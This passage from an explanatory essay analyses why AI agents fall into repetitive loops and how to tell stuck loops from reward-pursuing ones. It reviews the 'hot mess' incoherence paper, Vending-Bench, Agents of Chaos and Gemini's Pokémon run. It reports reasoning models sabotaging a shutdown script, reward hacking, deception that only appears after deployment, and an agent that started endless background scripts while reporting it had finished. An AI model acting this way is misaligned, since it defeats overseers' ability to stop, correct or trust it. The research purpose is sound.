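They also averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, which is called ensembling. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and the bias stayed the same. For example, a model that is equally likely to give the right answer or one particular wrong answer has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. Averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.125 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent can rarely average its actions this way, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

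### How the measure treats loops

Models often loop at low temperature, and a loop that recurs on every greedy run has no variance, so the measure counts it as bias. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, but the looping model may be stuck and pursuing nothing.

Raising the temperature can change a loop's error-incoherence without changing its cause. When a Llama 3 or Gemma 3 model gave no readable answer, the researchers recorded equal probabilities for all the options. If a model loops on every greedy run of a four-option question and never answers, each run therefore counts as (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which gives a squared bias of 0.75, no variance and an error-incoherence of 0. At a higher temperature, the same model might loop in 40 per cent of runs and answer correctly in the rest, which would give an error-incoherence of 0.6. A loop that training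 had rewarded would also score 0.6 if it occurred at the same rate and the other runs were correct.

The coding results have a similar limitation. If an agent passes a software test in a fraction p of its runs, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Their sum is 1 − p, so error-incoherence for that test is p. A test that the agent never passes counts as pure bias, even if the agent fails it in a different way each time. When an agent reached the limit of 250 messages or one hour, Hägele and colleagues scored the program as if the agent had changed nothing. An agent that looped until the limit on every run would therefore appear perfectly consistent, whichever commands it was repeating.

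Getting stuck can even lower the score. In the optimiser experiment, the smaller networks stagnated when they could no longer follow the correct path, which reduced their variance.

Other loops count as variance. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovers. Because most runs go well, these loops would raise error-incoherence. They may well be stuck loops, but their rarity doesn't prove it, since a system could also pursue a proxy objective only in the few runs where it found an opportunity.

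An investigator therefore can't use error-incoherence to classify a single loop. At most, it can affect what they expect before testing one, and the evidence on incoherence comes mostly from failures other than loops. When Hägele and colleagues asked the three leading models for probabilities on GPQA, fewer than 2 per cent of responses were in the wrong format at any setting. A response that loops until it is cut off would normally lack a properly formatted answer, so the GPQA results for these models mainly describe attempts that finished with an answer.

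### Objections and replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the AI risk forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that error-incoherence does not measure the kind of coherence that matters for safety. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but its errors are tiny, and the figure is little reassurance that it would not pursue harmful goals. Conversely, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this measure. A stuck loop under greedy decoding is a practical example.

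Sohl-Dickstein replied that the model with low bias would still be safer in one respect, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would vary from run to run. This is a reasonable inference if the failures differ, but the four-option example shows that a model can score 0.9 even when all its failures are the same.

RobertM also argues that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias that reflects what a system is inclined to do. The small networks in the optimiser experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path, not because they had the wrong goal. So lower bias in larger networks may show only that they are more able.

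In the discussion below the post, one of the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and said that the paper had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are related. The revised version uses "error-incoherence" instead. Loops show the difference between consistency across runs and within a run especially clearly, because a model that gets stuck on a different sentence in every run is inconsistent across runs even though each run is highly repetitive.

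A second critic on the forum questioned the finding about reasoning length. On some questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two answers, while a long one can support several. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers regardless of the model. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for its overall difficulty but doesn't rule this out, because the range of answers that long arguments can support is a property of the question.

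Causation could also run the other way, with a model reasoning for longer on a particular attempt because it is already unsure. Raising the reasoning budget, the setting for how much a model should reason, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model tested except Sonnet 4. This gives some reason to doubt that length itself causes the inconsistency. An investigator who sees a long, repetitive transcript therefore shouldn't assume that its length caused the failure.

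RobertM accepts that the paper could have reported a link between task length and incoherence, but rejects its conclusions about far more capable systems. Sohl-Dickstein defends the extrapolation, arguing that researchers have often found regular relationships between model size and error that hold from toy systems up to very capable ones. He expects measurements of this kind to predict the failures of future systems better than thought experiments do.

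That defence is stronger for total error than for the mixture of bias and variance. Total error fell as the models grew, but error-incoherence rose or fell depending on the difficulty of the questions and the model family. A trend whose direction changes between groups of questions is hard to extrapolate. A particular task also becomes easier as models improve, which should make errors on it more consistent. Hägele and colleagues expect more incoherent failures overall because people will give better models longer and harder tasks. That is plausible, but it is partly a prediction about how people will use the models.

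RobertM also complained that the paper largely ignores systems that deceive their overseers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that deception would count as bias, because such a system would consistently cause an outcome its developers didn't want. This is true only if the outcome occurs during the measurements. A system that behaved well in every test and pursued a loop only after release would add nothing to the measured bias.

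### Follow-up studies

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that even a perfectly coherent model can give varying answers. It may read an ambiguous question differently on different attempts, or it may be indifferent between answers, so that trivial cues decide its choice. As an example of ambiguity, they cite an experiment in which reasoning models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their assigned problems. The sabotage largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Similarly, an agent told to keep checking a website until it is "stable" might stop after two checks in one run and continue for hours in another, because the instruction allows both.

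Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had obviously desirable answers. They sampled 20 responses to each question from every model on their main list, then had Claude Opus 4.8 group the responses so that no single agent could sincerely hold positions from two different groups. Their score is the entropy of the split between groups. It is 0 if all 20 responses agree and about 0.20, using natural logarithms, if one disagrees with the other 19.

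The models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0.06 on average, less than a third of the score that one dissenting response per question would give. Models that researchers had trained further on narrow sets of examples were less consistent, scoring 0.10 to 0.85 higher. One that had learned to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities when the researchers asked it 20 times who it was.

Graham and colleagues present this as a contrast with the hot mess results. They also report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on Hägele and colleagues' raw data. This seriously challenges the link between size and incoherence, which was already the weaker of the two main findings. The questionnaire is a weaker challenge because its questions are short and clear. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models become more consistent on easy questions, and they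 found the most incoherence on long tasks, which the questionnaire didn't test. Graham and colleagues don't claim to have shown that leading models are coherent.

One of the least consistent models in the study had learned from examples of exploiting a stated measure instead of doing the work. It also lost 20 points on a test of school mathematics, so its training had damaged its general ability. Training a model to exploit a proxy can therefore leave it inconsistent elsewhere, and scattered behaviour doesn't show that a model's loops are unrelated to what training taught it.

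*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) also provides a little evidence about consistency within a run. It examines the reasons that failed agents gave for their actions. The agents contradicted themselves in 0.43 per cent of cases in the quarter with the least dense reasoning and 1.89 per cent in the quarter with the most dense. The direction agrees with the finding on reasoning length, but contradictions were rare and the correlation was only 0.04, so the result reveals little about why any particular agent failed.

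### When the reward itself is wrong

Hägele and colleagues make an exception that matters more for loops than any of their main findings. They divide bias into two parts:

BIAS = BIAS_MESA + BIAS_SPEC

BIAS_MESA is the average deviation of the model's behaviour from the objective used in training. BIAS_SPEC is the deviation of that objective from the one the developers intended. As a model becomes more capable, it should get better at meeting its training objective, so both the variance and BIAS_MESA should shrink. But greater ability does not correct the objective itself, so if the objective is wrong, BIAS_SPEC may come to account for most of the remaining error.

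Suppose the training objective is off by 1. A weak system misses that objective by a further 0.5 in the same direction, on average, with a variance of 1. Its total error is 1.5² + 1 = 3.25, and its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 0.31. A stronger system misses by a further 0.05, with a variance of 0.05. Its total error is 1.05² + 0.05, about 1.15, and its error-incoherence is 0.04. The stronger system fails far more consistently because it is better at what training rewarded.

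This is how a rewarded loop can arise. As a boat in CoastRunners collects points more reliably, it also circles more reliably instead of finishing the race. The language model rewarded for length is a similar case, since it learned to repeat itself as training went on.

Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks involved a seriously misspecified reward. The models therefore had little opportunity to exploit a faulty reward, so their experiments can't show how often systems fall into rewarded loops. In an account for a wider audience, they conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) and badly chosen training goals. Their results are not a reason to stop looking for a proxy objective behind a loop.

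BIAS_SPEC also leaves open whether a system is pursuing the faulty reward as it runs, since a loop repeated out of habit and one repeated to get the reward can produce the same bias.

### Setting the starting odds

The hot mess results give an investigator some reason to expect a stuck loop when the task is long and hard, the failures vary from run to run, and training probably didn't reward repetition. They give much less reason to expect one when the task is easy or the loop increases something the reward counted, such as points or length.

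Even a generous allowance for these results shouldn't outweigh a good test. Suppose an investigator considers a stuck loop and a pursued loop equally likely, then raises the odds of a stuck loop to 2 to 1 because of the hot mess argument. The investigator then runs a payoff test and finds that the behaviour follows the outcome, a result ten times as likely for a pursued loop as for a stuck one. The odds are now 5 to 1 in favour of a pursued loop. Without the hot mess argument they would have been 10 to 1, which would lead to the same diagnosis.

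The starting odds matter more when nobody can run such a test, such as when only a transcript survives. A count of earlier loops in similar systems, where experiments had established the cause of each loop, would then be a better guide to those odds than error-incoherence. It would measure loops directly and could include systems whose rewards were wrong.

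## Working through an agent that repeats its actions

Several research groups have counted loops in agents that use tools. They did not sort the loops by cause, so an investigator can't use their figures as starting odds for one cause over another, but the figures do show how common repetition is. Seah and colleagues had two open models, E and F, attempt 119 cybersecurity exercises ten times each. In each exercise, the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Model E made the same call with the same arguments at least three turns running in 28.9 per cent of its attempts, and Model F did so in 12.4 per cent. Successive steps in the models' written reasoning were nearly identical in 55.3 per cent of Model E's attempts and 3.6 per cent of Model F's.

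However, Model E tended to solve more of the exercises than Model F. Model F gave up in about 40 per cent of its failed attempts and Model E in fewer than 10 per cent, and an agent that gives up early has less time to loop. On the harder set of exercises, about 81 per cent of Model E's failed attempts ran out of tokens, but doubling the token allowance barely raised its success rate. Adding randomness by raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 increased the number of different calls Model E made on the easier set by about 142 per cent, but lowered its average score by 39 per cent.

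Whether a repeated call counts as a loop depends on its result. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a call as a repeat only if the agent has made it before and got the same result. In its example, an agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. One tool found an unvisited server, and another marked a server as visited. The agent searched three times without marking the server it had found, so it got the same coordinates each time. This is a good candidate for a stuck loop because the missing step is clear from the record. But the same rule would also catch harmless repeats, such as checking an unfinished download. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), which classifies faults in how coding agents work, treats weak progress, rather than repetition alone, as the main sign of a redundant step.

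Agents that repeat themselves sometimes succeed. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated from the third time an agent takes the same action in the same state. Its agent repeated steps in 44 of 134 household tasks, 64 of 100 map-reading tasks and 51 of 100 cooking tasks, but still completed 14 of the 44, 3 of the 64 and 7 of the 51. *OdysseyArena* (2026) interprets immediate, fruitless repetition as a sign that an agent can't work out hidden rules. That is plausible for its puzzles about lights and software packages, but an agent that repeated an action for another reason would get the same count.

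### Ruling out the surrounding program

An agent consists of a language model and a program that passes the model its input, carries out its calls and ends the run. This program affects how much looping an investigator can see. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares two agents that operate websites. Repeats made up about 21 per cent of one agent's actions and 19 per cent of the other's. The programs ended a run if the agent took the same action more than three times while seeing the same thing, so the data could not include longer loops of that kind.

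The program can also cause the loop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine what they call infinite agentic loops, in which an agent's output keeps triggering further model calls or actions and no effective limit ends the cycle. In one of their examples, a program asks a model for a plan. If the program can't parse the reply, it discards the error and asks again, with no limit on retries. The program doesn't send the model the error, so the model may well make the same mistake again.

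Hou and colleagues built a tool that looks for such cycles in source code and ran it on 6,549 agent projects. It reported 74 suspected faults, and they confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Retries without a limit accounted for 17, repeated tool calls for 16 and conversations between agents for 14. In 26 cases, the program relied on the model's output to end the cycle. Some programs had a limit in the wrong place. For example, a cap on one agent's turns doesn't end the cycle if an outer loop keeps restarting that agent.

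The researchers confirmed these faults by reading the code rather than watching loops run, so the 68 cases are places where a loop could run on. They also left out agents that make no progress for reasons the code doesn't reveal. A missing limit explains why a loop can continue, but not why the model keeps giving the same reply. To find out, an investigator should save the exact text the model received on each turn. If the program dropped an error message, the investigator can restore it and run the task again. If the model then corrects itself, it needed the message, and there is no reason to look for a hidden objective.

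In o3-mini's worst run of the vending-machine simulation in Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), the model began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, such as an announcement that it was moving on to the next day. The program could not carry these out and replied "Continue on your mission by using your tools", which did not mention the format. The model then failed to make a working call for about 1,300 messages. The model made the original mistake, but a more specific reply might have ended the loop.

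The program's rules can also distort a payoff test. Each agent paid a $2 daily fee, and Backlund and Petersson tried removing it for GPT-4o mini. Sales did not increase, and the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. They suggest it lacked the pressure of a recurring cost. But the program ended a run early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. Without a fee, this rule could no longer end an idle run, so the records could contain more waiting even if the agent's behaviour had not changed.

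Faults in the task deserve the same attention. Seah and colleagues searched the failed attempts for error messages and found signs of trouble with the computing environment in 40 per cent of Model F's and 13 per cent of Model E's. The instructions for one exercise directed the agent to use a file called encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, and this led directly to four failures in ten attempts. In another attempt, an agent said on two consecutive turns that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its calls, so its repetition looks like a failed effort to stop.

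### Loops between agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to email, a chat server and a command line, and invited twenty researchers to try to make them misbehave. Early on, two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner shut one of them down. In fact, a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them writing. The agents' messages alone would not have been enough to identify the cause.

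The researchers then tried to create loops on purpose. They asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. Next they asked it to record the time of each check in the file it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and reported that it had finished. The loop was now running in ordinary software, so changing the model's temperature could not have stopped it.

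The longest loop began when a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and designed a protocol for working together. Every reply followed the instruction, which set no stopping point, so the loop can be explained without supposing that the agents were stuck or had a proxy objective. An investigator could check this by withdrawing the instruction and removing the recurring job that Flux had scheduled to look for new messages from Ash.

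In another exchange, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed twin. After about six minutes, it resolved the confusion and ended the conversation.

### The right goal and a false belief

Flux's confusion was brief, but an agent that acts on wrong information for longer can look very much like one that pursues a proxy objective. The wrong information, called a false belief here for convenience, may come from the agent's training, its notes or the text so far. The agent's actions have a purpose and may adapt to obstacles, but it is seeking what its users asked for, and the loop brings it no closer. This is a stuck loop because its actual effects don't explain why it continues. The T-38 pilot who was trying to steady his aircraft was in a similar loop.

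Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes several such episodes. Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to the video game Pokémon Blue. The model received a screenshot and some information from the game's memory, chose which buttons to press, and kept a list of goals. Every 100 turns, Zhang's program replaced the record of the model's actions with a summary, and every 25 turns another copy of the model criticised its play.

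In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the player has to bring him an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini acted as though it needed the TEA and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over. Its assigned goal was to beat the game, and getting past the guard served that goal. An investigator who saw only the search could easily have concluded that the agent had come to value TEA for its own sake. If a character in the game had said that the TEA was in another town, the agent would probably have gone there, which is the result expected from a pursued loop in a payoff test.

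Such errors can last because of what Google's report calls "context poisoning". Once a false statement has entered the goals and summaries, the model reads it again on every turn, so clearing the latest turns would leave copies behind. The copy of the model that was supposed to catch mistakes sometimes contributed to these fixations.

Vending-Bench produced similar errors. Suppliers confirmed each order with an expected delivery date, and the agents assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. Sometimes they came later in the day. When an attempt to stock the machine then failed, the agent could have waited, but many strayed from the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to him every day with shorter and shorter deadlines, eventually one second, and demanded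 $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. Someone who read only the emails might think the agent was pursuing compensation.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes a meltdown as a change from coherent but incorrect behaviour to incoherent looping, and detects it from the entropy of the agent's recent tool calls. Haiku's emails don't clearly fit either description, since the demands were absurd but followed from a single mistake. Entropy wouldn't identify the cause either, because an agent that calls only one tool has zero entropy whatever its reason for calling it.

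A full memory doesn't seem to explain the models' failures in Vending-Bench. Across nine models, the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.167 with the day the memory filled up, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after that point. These models date from February 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the way they failed suggests a test.

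### Correcting the belief

An investigator can test whether a loop comes from a false belief or a wrong objective by giving the agent the correct fact and seeing whether the loop stops. One Vending-Bench run came close to this by accident. Gemini 2.0 Flash had declared its business a failure and stopped working. Hundreds of messages later, it noticed that an email about its goods was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It correctly inferred that the goods had arrived, gave instructions to restock and made some sales. The return to selling suggests that the agent still had its assigned goal, although this was one run and nobody controlled what else changed.

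The agent has to accept the correction, and contrary evidence may not be enough to persuade it. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent could not stock its machine and announced that it had closed the business. It then saw the daily fee still leaving its account, which was good evidence that the business was open, but it treated the fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. Before drawing any conclusion from the agent's behaviour, an investigator should therefore ask it to state the corrected fact.

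In the second Pokémon run, the prompt told Gemini to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. Google's report describes this as at least partly successful, because the model avoided several errors that came from knowledge of other versions of the game. But the instruction applied from the start and covered everything the model knew about the game, including knowledge that would have helped. A more precise test would be to wait until the search for TEA had begun, then tell the model that this version of the game contains no such item. The investigator would also have to correct the agent's goals and summaries. It would be better not to mention the drink at first, because the agent might take up an easy solution regardless of what had kept it searching. An unrelated message of similar length would serve as a comparison, as with any inserted text.

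The corrected fact should matter to the assigned goal but not to the suspected proxy. For example, an investigator could tell Haiku that the goods were in its storage room. If Haiku then stopped sending emails and stocked the machine, the false belief would explain the emails. If it accepted that it had the goods but still demanded $30,500 for the destruction of its business, compensation would become a more plausible objective. A habit of writing angry emails could also persist after the correction, so the investigator would still need a payoff test.

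Some loops come from a missing plan rather than a wrong fact. Gemini had trouble with mazes in which the exit looked close but could only be reached by a long detour. Another copy of the model, prompted by the program to solve such a maze all at once, sometimes found the whole route. Giving the route to an agent in this position should help, but correcting a fact wouldn't.

### An invented case

In this invented case, a coding agent has to repair a fault in a calendar program. It runs the program's automatic tests 40 times in a row without changing anything, and the same two tests fail each time. The records show that the agent received every result in full and that the surrounding program did not resend the command. The investigator tells the agent that the results don't vary between runs. The agent repeats this correctly when asked but keeps running the tests, so a belief that the failures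 are random doesn't explain the loop.

The company's software gives the agent one credit for each completed run of the test suite and displays the total. The company introduced the credits to encourage careful checking. Earning credits is therefore a candidate objective that the investigator can identify without relying on the loop itself. The investigator starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the loop is stuck rather than serving a proxy objective, based on past loops with known causes and a small allowance for the hot mess findings.

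Each test result changes the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two explanations. The investigator raises the temperature moderately, and the loop vanishes. Suppose this happens with probability 0.8 if the loop is stuck and 0.4 if it is pursued. The odds become

9 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 18 to 1 in favour of stuck.

The investigator then restores the original temperature and moves the credit to a command that checks the layout of the code. The instructions mention the change, and the test suite's output stays the same. The agent stops rerunning the tests and starts rerunning the layout check. Suppose this has a probability of 0.02 if the loop is stuck and 0.7 if it is pursued. The odds are now

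18 × 0.02 to 1 × 0.7, or 0.36 to 0.7.

The probability of pursuit is therefore 0.7/1.06, or about 66 per cent, up from about 5 per cent after the temperature test. The payoff test has a much larger effect because its result is 35 times as likely under one explanation as under the other, while the temperature test's result is only twice as likely.

The next table shows how the answer changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

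| Changed assumption | Probability of pursuit |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| The starting odds are 4 to 1 | 81% |
| The starting odds are 49 to 1 | 26% |
| The temperature result is equally likely either way | 80% |
| A stuck agent follows the credit with probability 0.1 | 28% |
| A pursuing agent follows the credit with probability 0.35 | 49% |

The figure of 0.02 needs the most scrutiny. A stuck agent might start using the layout check just because the new instructions mention it, or might read the credit as a request to use it. If that happened one time in ten, a stuck loop would again be the better explanation. The investigator could estimate this by mentioning the layout check in another run without attaching a credit. If the agent switched then too, the payoff result would be much weaker evidence against a stuck loop.

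The calculation leaves out rewarded habits. We can add them by starting with odds of 8 to 1 to 1 for a stuck loop, a habit and a pursued loop. If we assume that a habit responds to temperature as a pursued loop does and to the moved credit as a stuck loop does, the probability of pursuit is about 67 per cent. This is almost the same as before, because the payoff result counts against both of the other explanations.

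### When the tests are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, within each explanation, the result of one test doesn't affect the chances of the other. Suppose that of 1,000 looping agents, 900 are stuck and 100 are pursuing the credit. The loop vanishes at the higher temperature in 720 of the stuck agents and 40 of the pursuing ones. If the tests are independent, about 14 of the 720 (2 per cent) and 28 of the 40 (70 per cent) also follow the credit. Pursuing agents then make up 66 per cent of those that show both results.

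But some agents may pursue the credit only weakly. Their loops would break easily under noise, and they would also be less likely to follow the credit when it moved. Of the 100 pursuing agents, 70 follow the credit. If these include all 60 whose loops survived the noise, only 10 of the other 40 follow it. That leaves about 14 stuck agents and 10 pursuing ones, so the probability of pursuit falls to 41 per cent. If instead all 40 follow the credit, it rises to 74 per cent. In every case, a pursuing agent's separate probabilities are the same: 0.4 for its loop breaking under noise and 0.7 for following the credit.

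Running the same test five times would show little more than running it once, because if the wording of the instructions caused the agent to switch commands, the same wording will probably do so again. The investigator would learn more by moving the credit to a different command with new wording, or by removing it. An agent that pursues the credit should then have no reason to keep rerunning either command.

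### How a stuck loop can become a rewarded one

Suppose the agent first repeated the tests because it couldn't find the fault, before any training rewarded test runs. The company then trains it with a score that gives 10 points for repairing the fault and 1 point for each completed test run. An attempt that repairs the fault after three test runs earns 13 points, while a stuck attempt with 40 runs earns 40. This training will make rerunning the tests more likely, so the stuck loop becomes a rewarded one. The agent may also learn to seek points through whatever actions earn them, which would make the loop a pursued one.

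A score with a less obvious fault could have a similar but weaker effect. If training rewards only the final repair, it may still reinforce every action in a successful attempt, including test runs that contributed nothing. Over many attempts, training should tend to discourage repetition if repetition makes success less likely. With few attempts, or if success usually takes many test runs, the agent could continue to make useless ones.

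The score can contribute to the loop even if a copy of the model from before this training also loops. Investigators should therefore compare how often the earlier and later copies loop, and on which tasks. If the earlier copy loops only on faults it can't repair and the later copy also loops on easy ones, the score has probably added to the problem. Correcting the score and retraining could remove the repetition on easy tasks, but the agent would still need to learn how to find the fault on hard ones.
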